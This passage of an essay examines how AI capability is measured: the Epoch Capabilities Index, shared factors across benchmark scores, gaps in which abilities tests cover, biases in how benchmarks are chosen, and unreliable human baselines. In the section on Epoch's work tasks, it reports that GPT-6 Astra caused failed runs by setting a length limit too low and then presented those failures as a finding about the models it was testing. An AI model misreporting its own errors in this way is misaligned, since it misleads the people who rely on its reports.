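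They suggest two ways to interpret these numbers. The first is to express a difference as a share of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which only helps people who know both models. The second is to convert capability into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Capability and time horizon are closely related, with an R² of 0.85, meaning that the predictions account for 85% of the variation. But the time horizons came from software tasks, so the conversion doesn't show how a model compares with people at drawing or geography.

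### How well one number fits

The average R² is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The typical error across the whole dataset is about ten percentage points. This is a good fit for a statistical model that uses one number per AI system, which is why the index is useful even though Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully describe an AI system's abilities. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fits as well as the S-shaped curve.

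Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic had optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. An uneven profile of abilities would show up in these errors, which an index value leaves out.

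The researchers also tested whether the index rewards developers for training towards well-known benchmarks. They estimated capabilities twice, once from recent benchmarks on which a major developer had published results and once from recent benchmarks on which none had. The estimates from the publicised set were 0.12 units higher, roughly a tenth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the difference could be due to chance. A subtler problem is that the statistical model uses each benchmark's overall score, because results on single questions are often unavailable. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without adding information.

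### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the live version of this statistical model. It covered 59 benchmarks and 264 AI models in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The formula is the same, but Epoch now fits it with Bayesian statistics, which produces a range of plausible values for each AI model instead of a single estimate. The published score is the average of that range. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the index has no maximum.

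A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get an index value. Since the latest revision, at least four of its scores must also be between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about a model's ability. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero, and corrects for known errors in the tests. In an older version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the problems in the main tiers had errors, so Epoch scaled the scores up so that the highest achievable score counted as 100%.

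If a model has results at several reasoning settings, Epoch keeps the highest for each benchmark. This is a sensible partial solution to the elicitation problem, because a poor result at a low setting no longer lowers the model's score. But the index still combines those best results across benchmarks, so it does not measure the model's strongest ability.

Index values can also change after a model's release. Lee had put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it was at 166 by late October, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Because the fit estimates everything jointly, new results for other models can shift a model's value slightly even if its own scores stay the same.

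Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low values despite being very capable in their own field. Suppose, for example, that two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. One model scores 50% on each, while a specialist scores 99% on one and 1% on the other. Leaving aside the small penalty, the least-squares fit puts both models at 150, because predicting 50% on each benchmark minimises the squared error. The specialist would be at 173 if judged only on its better benchmark and at 127 if judged only on its worse one. The index is therefore compensatory, meaning that high scores offset low ones, much as they do in a mean.

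Few general-purpose models have profiles as lopsided as that. If many did, a single number would fit their benchmark scores much worse than it does. This fit is the best argument for treating the index as a measure of one ability, but the argument depends on why benchmark scores rise and fall together.

### Claudiness

Principal component analysis can show whether models' scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variance between models as possible, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. If the benchmarks all measured unrelated things, no single component would capture much more of the variance than the others.

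Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies this to the data behind the index. The leading component captures about half of the variance, and all the benchmarks have positive, fairly similar weights in it. Since models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, Epoch calls this component "general capability".

The next component is borderline significant, barely larger than what random data of the same shape would produce. It gives positive weights to agentic tests, such as operating a computer or doing office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, while the five lowest are all from OpenAI.

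Both components depend partly on estimated scores. Standard principal component analysis needs a complete table, so Epoch filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. These estimates follow the existing pattern, so they would not show that a model was unexpectedly good or bad at a test it had not taken. A different way of filling the gaps might well make a borderline component disappear. The general component is less vulnerable to this, because studies that used only complete data found an even larger one.

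### Deep or contingent

A common component could exist for two reasons, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

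Early language models trained only to predict the next word in largely unfiltered web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks, which suggests a deep ability. DeepMind's AlphaGo, by contrast, was superhuman at go and could do nothing else. For current models, Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's investment in agentic coding did not by itself make Claude exceptional at mathematics. Epoch suggests heavy spending on specialised training data might be stronger evidence, though developers could be buying that data even if the skills it teaches transfer widely.

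A cleaner test would be to find an unusual ability that nobody had trained for and check whether it follows the general component. But it is hard to tell which abilities are unusual without knowing what is in the training data. The benchmarks that get noticed are also a biased sample, because people pay more attention to tests on which the best models do badly.

If the scores depend on one underlying ability (the "deep" explanation), a limit on it would slow progress on all abilities at once, while if developers are improving separate abilities (the "contingent" explanation), each could reach its own limit or keep improving for as long as developers funded the work. Neither explanation implies that a limit would be near human level.

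### What else the common factor might measure

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes g as a statistical summary of these correlations from g as a single capacity that causes them. The correlations establish only the summary, and in AI models they could have other causes. Developers design each model to improve on earlier ones, train it on much the same text as their competitors use, and aim for good results on known benchmarks. Newer models therefore do better than older ones on most tests, whether or not a single ability connects the tests.

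Model size is one alternative explanation for a common factor in benchmark scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in results from a public leaderboard of open models appeared to be largely a proxy for size. A statistical model that separated size from ability predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on size trends. Size surely contributes to ability, so a factor that follows it could still measure something real. But a factor that mainly reflects a model's size is weak evidence of what else the model can do.

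Benchmark scores may also correlate because newer models are better at everything. Krakauer took 19 models with scores on all of five well-known benchmarks and found that one component explained 90% of the variance. After he removed each benchmark's upward trend over time, it still explained 77%. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar result with more recent models, using 96 model configurations from a July 2026 snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the analysis. The main factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, and 59.6% after adjustment for release date. The size of that drop is very uncertain, with an interval from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. In both studies, a substantial common factor remained after removing the trend, so improvement over time explains only part of the correlation.

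Krakauer also argues that the common factor is breaking up as developers specialise. On four benchmarks, the main component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among those from late 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, too few to establish a decline. When models all score near the top of the same tests, their scores also differ less, which tends to weaken correlations even if their abilities have not changed.

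His evidence for groups of abilities beneath the common factor needs similar care. After the main component is removed, what is left of the five benchmarks' scores correlates at −0.24 on average. This negative average is an artefact of the method rather than evidence of a trade-off between abilities. The component weights the benchmarks almost equally, so removing it forces each model's remainders to add up to nearly zero, and five quantities that vary equally and always add up to zero have an average correlation of exactly −0.25. The pairs of benchmarks that remain positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlate at 0.59, and school arithmetic and short programming tasks at 0.53, though 19 models are a small sample for such details.

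Zhu tested more directly what a single number leaves out by hiding one of four benchmarks of professional and agentic work at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A single index, the mean of those eleven, accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. Three factors did slightly better than the single index with the linear prediction methods, which were the most accurate, but worse with methods based on decision trees. A single number therefore summarizes most of the differences between models on these tests but leaves out a little useful information.

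A strong common factor can also reflect the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It interprets this as a limitation of current evaluation, since many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing, and proposes a test of more basic and distinct cognitive tasks. If that interpretation is right, different tests could produce a weaker common factor for the same models.

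### Rising together at different levels

Even if the deep explanation were completely right and every benchmark followed one ability perfectly, this would not show that the ability is near human level. The table shows two abilities for each of five imaginary models, measured in standard deviations from the human average.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual common sense | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | −6 | −2 |
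| B | +3 | −5 | −1 |
| C | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| D | +5 | −3 | +1 |
| E | +6 | −2 | +2 |

The correlation between the models' abilities in mathematics and visual common sense is exactly 1, and a single component explains all of the variance. Yet every model is far better than people at mathematics and far worse at visual common sense.

This happens because a correlation depends only on how the models differ from each other. If we subtract 4 from every mathematics score and add 4 to every visual score, both columns become −2, −1, 0, +1, +2. The correlation is unchanged, but the scores no longer show how the models compare with people. The difficulty parameter in the logistic model also removes this information. A benchmark gets a low difficulty if most models do well on it and a high difficulty if most do badly, however hard people find it. Epoch's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and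 underperforms at math* (2026) explains that the index reflects how hard tasks are for AI models on average, "not how difficult they are for humans".

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, and both summarise performance across many tasks. Unlike an IQ score, though, an index value of 100 or 150 does not show how a model compares with people. IQ scores allow that comparison because test designers set the average of a human reference group at 100.

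Epoch's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering have the same limitation. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in one domain. Epoch then rescales the results so that GPT-5 is again at 150. GPT-5 therefore has the same value in both domains, and would even if it were far better than people at one and far worse at the other. GPT-6 Astra's 170 for mathematics means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general value of 170, but does not show how it compares with mathematicians.

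A strong common factor does help with one step in the argument from a score to a ceiling. An ordinary average can hide a peak, but if one number determined all of a model's scores, anyone who knew the pattern could work out each score from that number. In the imaginary example, a mean of 0 would imply +4 for mathematics and −4 for visual common sense. The aggregate would then be evidence of superhuman mathematics rather than of a ceiling near human level.

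With real benchmarks, the recovered profile is a set of predicted scores, and each needs its own human baseline. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini, at its medium reasoning setting, with an index value of about 142, a score of 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. Whether either score is above human level depends on how people do on that test, which does not affect the index value. An index value near 142 could set a limit near human level on all the tested abilities only if people's scores on every benchmark also corresponded to about 142, and they do not. Most people do very well on visual reasoning tests and score near chance on questions like those in GPQA, while many models do the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four abilities instead of one because a single index cannot produce both patterns.

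## Which abilities the tests cover

An average or an index summarises only the tests that go into it. A claim about "most" of a model's abilities goes beyond those tests, and it has no definite meaning until someone says which abilities count and how much weight each one gets. For example, splitting arithmetic into addition, subtraction, multiplication and division adds three to the number of abilities at which models outperform people, even though no model has changed.

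A single exception would refute the claim that no ability lies well above human level, however unimportant that ability is. The claim therefore doesn't depend on how abilities are weighted, but it does require a complete list of them, since the exception could be an ability nobody tested. Gaps in coverage weaken this claim much more than they weaken the claim that at least one ability is well above human level. If a model beats every specialist on one fair test, that result holds whatever the other tests leave out.

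### Lists drawn from minds, jobs and use

Some lists of abilities come from psychology, such as the ten domains behind the AGI Score. These lists cover human abilities well, and there is a century of research on how to test those abilities. But the lists may leave out skills that only models have, as Morris and colleagues worried. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose another such list in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, and they also expect that AI systems will turn out to have cognitive processes that people lack.

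Other lists come from jobs, usually starting with O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks that make up hundreds of occupations. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, describe how OpenAI built the GDPval test suite this way. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP, chose 44 occupations with a substantial amount of digital work, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation.

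Test suites built from lists of professional skills may also miss weaknesses in basic abilities. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) point out that O\*NET's skills are mostly those that distinguish one worker from another. Employers can assume that applicants can see where things are and remember what happened that morning, so these lists hardly mention such abilities, but an AI model may lack them.

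A complete list of tasks is hard to make even for one line of work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the research workflow of a leading AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and Epoch asks readers to point out any that are missing.

Researchers also disagree about which jobs matter. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that choosing domains by their share of GDP is a mistake, because AI's effects are so unevenly spread and many tasks do not justify the price of the best models. Their suite, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and covers eleven domains where they expect frontier models to matter most, including chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. These domains are a poor sample of the economy, so GDPval is better for estimating how models do across ordinary office work, but GDPx is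 better for finding a model's strongest abilities.

A third option is to count what people use AI for by matching real conversations with models to the tasks in O\*NET. Prunty and colleagues object that this records only how people have deployed today's systems. Users also tend to stop asking for things that a model does badly, and few ask for things they don't know it can do. A list based on use is therefore likely to miss a model's weaknesses and its least expected strengths.

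Whether a model counts as human-level can depend on which abilities are included. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He acknowledges that this definition leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. If it included them, the model would be much further from qualifying.

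In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) uses several definitions of AGI to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under those that look for a full cognitive profile or for efficient learning of new skills, and the result was unclear under definitions based on replacing labour. One person chose and scored the definitions, so the details are open to dispute, but the evidence was the same for each definition.

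### A measure over every computable environment

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence that avoids choosing a list, because it includes every task that a computer could simulate. They call each such task an environment. It takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum over all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

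Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simple environments count most and the sum stays finite.

But the length of a program depends on the language. Legg and Hutter measure it on a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and there are infinitely many such machines. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B. A model earns 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, while a person earns 0.5 in both. If the shortest program for A takes 5 bits and the one for B takes 10, A gets 32 times the weight of B, and the model's weighted average is 0.88. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, it is 0.12. The person scores 0.5 on both machines, so the model is far above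 human level on one and far below it on the other.

The choice of machine matters little for many purposes, because a fixed piece of translation code lets one machine run another's programs, so the lengths differ by at most a constant. But the theory doesn't guarantee that this constant is small, and a difference of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of a million.

In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed how strongly scores can depend on the choice of reference machine. On some machines, the shortest programs belong to environments that give no further reward once an agent departs from one particular behaviour, and these environments dominate the sum. Any agent that a computer could run, however foolish, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine of this kind. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to be optimal on a given reference machine, can score close to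 the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective. Choosing the machine implicitly sets the weights that a psychologist or an economist would choose by hand.

If every computable task counts as an ability, a human-level ceiling is trivially false. These tasks include multiplying 30-digit numbers quickly, and a model that can run a short program will beat any person at that. Anyone who takes such a ceiling seriously must have a narrower list of abilities in mind, and should state it.

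### What a random sample would show

Suppose that someone has settled on a list of ability areas, too long to test in full, and draws 38 of them at random. (Ho and colleagues fitted their index to 38 benchmarks.) The model turns out to be above human level in none of them. If a share p of all the areas were above human level, the chance of missing every one would be (1 − p)^38. This falls to 5% when

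p = 1 − 0.05^(1/38) ≈ 0.076

With 95% confidence, up to about 7.6% of all areas could still be above human level, or about 75 on a list of 1,000. To lower this limit to 1%, the tester would need to draw 299 areas at random and find none above human level, and even then a few could exist.

The calculation also assumes that the draws are independent, but benchmarks often overlap, as two tests of school mathematics do. If the 38 areas were so similar that they gave only as much information as ten independent draws, the limit would rise from 7.6% to about 26%.

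A sample like this is good evidence about what is common, so it could support the claim that models are at or below human level in most areas. It is poor evidence about rare cases, and a model's single best ability is the rarest case.

### How benchmarks get chosen

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that are text-based, short, easy to grade, possible for people and hard for current models, so benchmarks are not a random sample of tasks. Some of these preferences make models look better than they are overall, and others hide models' strengths.

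Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give ease of grading as one reason why benchmark scores run ahead of AI's economic effects. A task that a computer can grade is also a task on which developers can train a model automatically, so the ungraded abilities are probably ones at which models are weaker. This makes an aggregate flatter a model's general level. It does less harm to a search for peaks, since mathematics and programming are both easy to grade and likely places for a peak. (The exception is work that people cannot grade because it is beyond them.)

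The preference for text has a similar effect. The three suites that Brand and Burnham review are all meant to measure economically valuable digital work, but their designers chose tasks differently.

| Suite | Tasks | Average time for a person | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 real freelance projects whose output raters can see or hear | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law, revised to be harder for models | 2 hours | 30% |
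| GDPval | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |

On GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the score is the share of tasks on which human judges found the AI's work at least as good as a professional's. The best models did about as well as professionals, or better, on most of the written work but on almost none of the animation, product design and music. Brand and Burnham suspect that the software on the Remote Labor Index held models back, which may explain part of the difference. Models have improved since then. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% on the index with better software, about twice the next model's score. Even so, these models look much more capable on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

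Short tasks also tend to make models look better. In the AI research tests that Margondai and colleagues cite, the agents were ahead of people after two hours, but people were ahead after 32. Some long tasks would favour machines, though, such as reading every published paper on a disease without getting tired, and a suite of short tasks would miss those as well. Tasks can also be hard for reasons other than length. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks in the table, yet models did much worse on it than on GDPval. It is marked differently, against a list of required facts, but its designers also added irrelevant files and used language models to help make the tasks harder.

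That last step is an example of choosing tasks because models fail them. This lowers scores, which makes a model's general level look worse than it is, and it removes the tasks that would reveal a peak in the model's abilities. Evaluators sometimes remove tasks after the test has started. Epoch AI dropped a simple chart-making task from its set of real work tasks because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. This was reasonable, because Epoch had begun to automate that step and learned little more from testing it. But if every evaluator does this, most tests in use at any time will be ones that models have not yet mastered.

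The requirement that people can do the task also hides peaks, because it excludes anything beyond human ability. Together, the last two preferences can greatly weaken the evidence for a ceiling. Suppose that designers are only a fifth as likely to build and keep a test for an area where models are above human level as for any other area. If none of 38 tests chosen this way showed a model above human level, the share of all areas where models are above that level could be as high as 29%, instead of 7.6%. The one-fifth figure is invented. Because nobody knows the real one, a count of benchmarks cannot by itself put a limit on that share.

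### Ten faculties and a human sample

Burnell and colleagues try to improve coverage by listing what a mind needs to do, whether or not a test for it exists. They name eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these.

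They propose testing each faculty with several tasks in different formats. The tasks should stay private, so that the answers cannot have been in a model's training data, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI, while others should test the limits of human ability. A large sample of adults with at least a secondary education would take the same tests as the AI system, under the same conditions. The result for each faculty is the percentage of the sample that the AI system outperforms, and the ten percentages make up its cognitive profile.

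The paper illustrates this with hypothetical systems. One falls below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties, so it would probably struggle with some real tasks that most people can do. Another is above the median on all ten. A third is at or above the 99th percentile on all ten, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample of people captures the full range of human ability.

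This would be a clear improvement on most existing suites, especially for finding weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues find useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are also public, which makes their results less trustworthy. An aggregate of existing benchmarks therefore provides little evidence about four of the ten faculties.

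The framework would do less to reveal peaks. Once a system beats everyone in the sample, its percentage cannot rise. Each faculty is also so broad that its own score has to be an aggregate. Problem solving, for example, covers many specialised fields, so its score could hide a peak in any one of them. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to measure speed separately for every faculty, since a system that fixes a bug in a minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. Speed is not itself one of the ten faculties, because it depends partly on hardware. A summary of the ten that left out speed would omit one of the most obvious ways a machine can exceed people.

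### Tasks labelled by their demands

Another approach is to work out what existing tests already cover. Prunty and colleagues use the example of a high jumper to explain why this is difficult. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts is little use unless we also know how high the bar was. If we know she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. Most benchmarks record how often a model succeeds but not how difficult the tasks are.

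A method called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels", rates how much of each ability a benchmark question needs. Experts write a scoring guide for each ability, describing what a task at each level requires, and a language model uses the guides to label every question in the benchmark. In the version that Prunty and colleagues use, the levels run from 0, where the question doesn't need the ability, to 5. Most adults could meet a demand at level 1, but only a small minority could meet one at level 5.

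Suppose that only 20 questions in a suite of 1,000 are labelled as needing planning at level 4 or 5. A model could fail all of them and still score 98%, so the total score is almost no evidence of how well it handles difficult planning. Difficulty can also matter a lot within a single task. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs in the video game *Slay the Spire* at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest.

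Prunty and colleagues argue that using one language model to label the questions that test another is not circular, because the labelling model only applies guides that people wrote, and because models and human experts agree well on this kind of labelling. A more serious limit here is that the labels describe only existing tests. They can show that a suite has no difficult social tasks, but someone still has to write those tasks. If level 5 means a demand that a small minority of people can meet, success at level 5 does not show whether the model is at that minority's level or far above it.

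Prunty and colleagues first checked that this method could recover the known abilities of simulated agents, then used it to profile six AI systems on 18 abilities. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields how important each ability was for their work. Employees can judge what their own jobs require much more reliably than they can guess what an AI system will do.

The systems' performance varied more across abilities than across model families. The employees' answers were more uniform, and their activities shared a core of important abilities. For jobs like these, using a different occupation's weights may change a model's average only moderately.

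The battery takes its questions from existing benchmarks, so like them it under-represents perception, long-horizon planning and tool use. Having too few questions on perception and long-horizon planning probably makes models look better at whole jobs than they are. Having too few on tool use may do the opposite, because tools can make up for some of a model's weaknesses. The suitability scores also weight each ability by its importance without checking whether the model reaches the minimum that a task requires. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend the scores for choosing which uses of AI to try out, not as a substitute for the trial.

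### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch AI has compared its own index with the kind of work its staff do. In the October 2026 round, according to Mantell and Stewart, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get, plus a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch marked the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

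Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier criteria, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Models generally did better at well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needed judgement.

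In November Hong repeated the tests with six models, including the two newest leaders. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but on Epoch's work tasks, which the index does not include, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%. In October Fable's predecessor had been three points behind GPT-6 Astra on the index but level with it on the work tasks, so in both rounds the Claude model did somewhat better on these tasks than one would expect from the index alone.

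There were only 11 tasks in October, so the average gap is an imprecise estimate. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, an average gap of 17 points would be compatible with a true gap of anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30. The tasks also come from one small research organisation, and others may disagree with its idea of a good chart or a good experiment.

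The order reverses when the test covers different work. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, which has 206 tasks in eleven domains, although it did badly at software engineering. The two results are compatible. They suggest that "real work", like "intelligence", is not a single ability, and that models with nearly equal scores on a broad index can have opposite strengths.

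Neither result shows where the models' best abilities stop. Epoch gives its top mark to work that meets the standard it expects of its staff. A model that coded an interactive chart better than anyone at Epoch could, and in a hundredth of the time, would get the same credit for that part as a competent employee.

### When gaps do no harm

The best defence of broad suites is that they don't need to include every test, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A suite's coverage depends on how well its tests predict results on the ones it leaves out. A dozen varied benchmarks may therefore cover more than fifty similar ones, and a tenth test of scientific reasoning adds very little.

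In Zhu's test with hidden benchmarks, predictions from the average of the other benchmarks left 23% of the variance unexplained, which corresponds to a typical error of a little under half the standard deviation between models (the square root of 0.23 is 0.48). That is accurate enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but often not enough to put two leading models in the right order. Brand and Burnham judge the work suites similarly, expecting progress on them to go along with real usefulness, mostly in the form of better assistants for separate tasks.

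But all of these correlations come from abilities that somebody has tested. It is reasonable to extend them to a new test of a familiar kind, but much riskier to extend them to attention or social cognition, where good tests are scarce, or to an ability that only machines have. Predicting an ability from a model's other abilities is most likely to fail when that ability is a peak, because a peak by definition stands out from the rest.

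Correlations between models also don't show how the models compare with people. Someone who knew only the index could have guessed that GPT-6 Astra would be among the best AI players of *Slay the Spire* at its hardest difficulty, and it came second to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol among the models Epoch tested. But they could not have worked out from the index that Sol would win 20% of its runs, when top human players win an estimated 85%.

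## Placing people and models on the same scale

To compare a model with people, researchers have to give people the same tests. They have tested crowd workers, doctoral students working outside their own field, specialists, champions and whole committees, and a score from any of these groups can become "the human baseline". An aggregate score near human level therefore has no clear meaning unless readers know which people researchers tested and how.

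Human baselines for the same benchmark can be very far apart. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the benchmark, reported that unspecialised crowd workers got 34.5% right, where guessing would give 25%. It estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% without giving the test to a group of experts. Some of the questions came from real exams, and for these the paper used the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile (about 87% for US medical licensing). Where it had no such figure, it made "an educated guess". The estimate therefore describes a hypothetical panel with a top candidate for every subject. A model that scored 75% would be more than twice as accurate as the crowd workers and well below the panel, but it might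 still know more across the 57 subjects than any one person.

### Two expert scores on GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond consists of the 198 hardest questions in GPQA. The specialists who checked the questions for the benchmark's designers scored 81%, and skilled people from other fields scored 22%. Another group of specialists, recruited later by OpenAI, scored 70%.

Whether a model has surpassed human experts on Diamond can depend on which of the two expert scores is used. OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 was the first model to do so. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3%, which is higher than the score of the experts OpenAI recruited but lower than that of the original checkers.

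At least part of the gap comes from how the designers chose the questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), Diamond keeps questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The designers also included some questions that one expert answered correctly and the other got wrong through a clear mistake. Because at least one of the two experts answered each question correctly, the original experts could not have scored below 50% on Diamond, whatever their ability. The designers did not use the answers of OpenAI's recruits to select questions, so 70% is the better estimate of how a specialist would do.

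The same rule pushes the non-experts' score down. A question was included in Diamond only if at least two of the three non-experts who tried it got it wrong. If all three had guessed at random, they would have scored about 17% on the questions that survived. Their 22% is below the 25% that guessing normally gives, but it does not show that they did worse than guessing. A new group of non-experts would probably score higher on the same questions.

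Kelly and colleagues give figures for a similar effect in their exam of elementary prompts. Four people tried each of 315 candidate prompts and got 80.3% right. They then dropped every prompt that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with some others. The original answers to the remaining 136 prompts were 90.8% right, so removing prompts raised the human baseline by 10.5 points.

Some sources also mix up these figures. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists expert and non-expert scores of 65% and 34% for Diamond, but those scores are for the larger question set. *GPQA*, a documentation page for one implementation of the test, misattributes the 70% figure to the original paper. The confusion hardly matters for the newest models, which beat every version of the expert score, but it affects estimates of when models passed the experts and any index that uses one of these figures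 as its human reference point.

### Experts and committees

A majority vote among experts can score far higher than the average expert. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a benchmark of chemical reasoning from text and images, eight chemists answered the same 600 questions. They averaged 73.3%, but at least five of the eight chose the right answer on 94.0% of the questions, so a majority vote would have scored at least 94.0%. GPT-5.4 made 140 errors, so it scored about 77%, slightly above the average chemist and far below the majority vote.

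If each chemist had a 73.3% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, five or more would have been right only about 86% of the time. The committee probably did better than that because its members knew different things; one, for example, scored 94.1% within his own speciality.

Committees do not always help, though. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a study in which fifteen experts predicted the results of A/B tests, where a company shows two versions of something to different users to see which works better. The experts were right 48.5% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and their majority vote was right on 24 of 50 tests. They agreed so strongly that their fifteen predictions carried about as much information as those of two independent people, so pooling their votes mostly repeated the same mistakes. Whether "committee level" differs from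 "expert level" therefore depends on the task.

### How the researchers tested people

In a 2025 review, Kevin Wei and colleagues concluded that existing human baselines in AI evaluations were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-authored, lists among the baselines' faults small samples, samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

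Incentives, time limits and access to tools also vary widely between studies. The non-experts on GPQA could earn large bonuses and spent over half an hour per question with web access. The human baseline for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, came from teams that worked for four and a half hours with internet access. A crowd worker may lack the time or a reason to try hard, so a low score may reflect the pay as much as the worker's ability.

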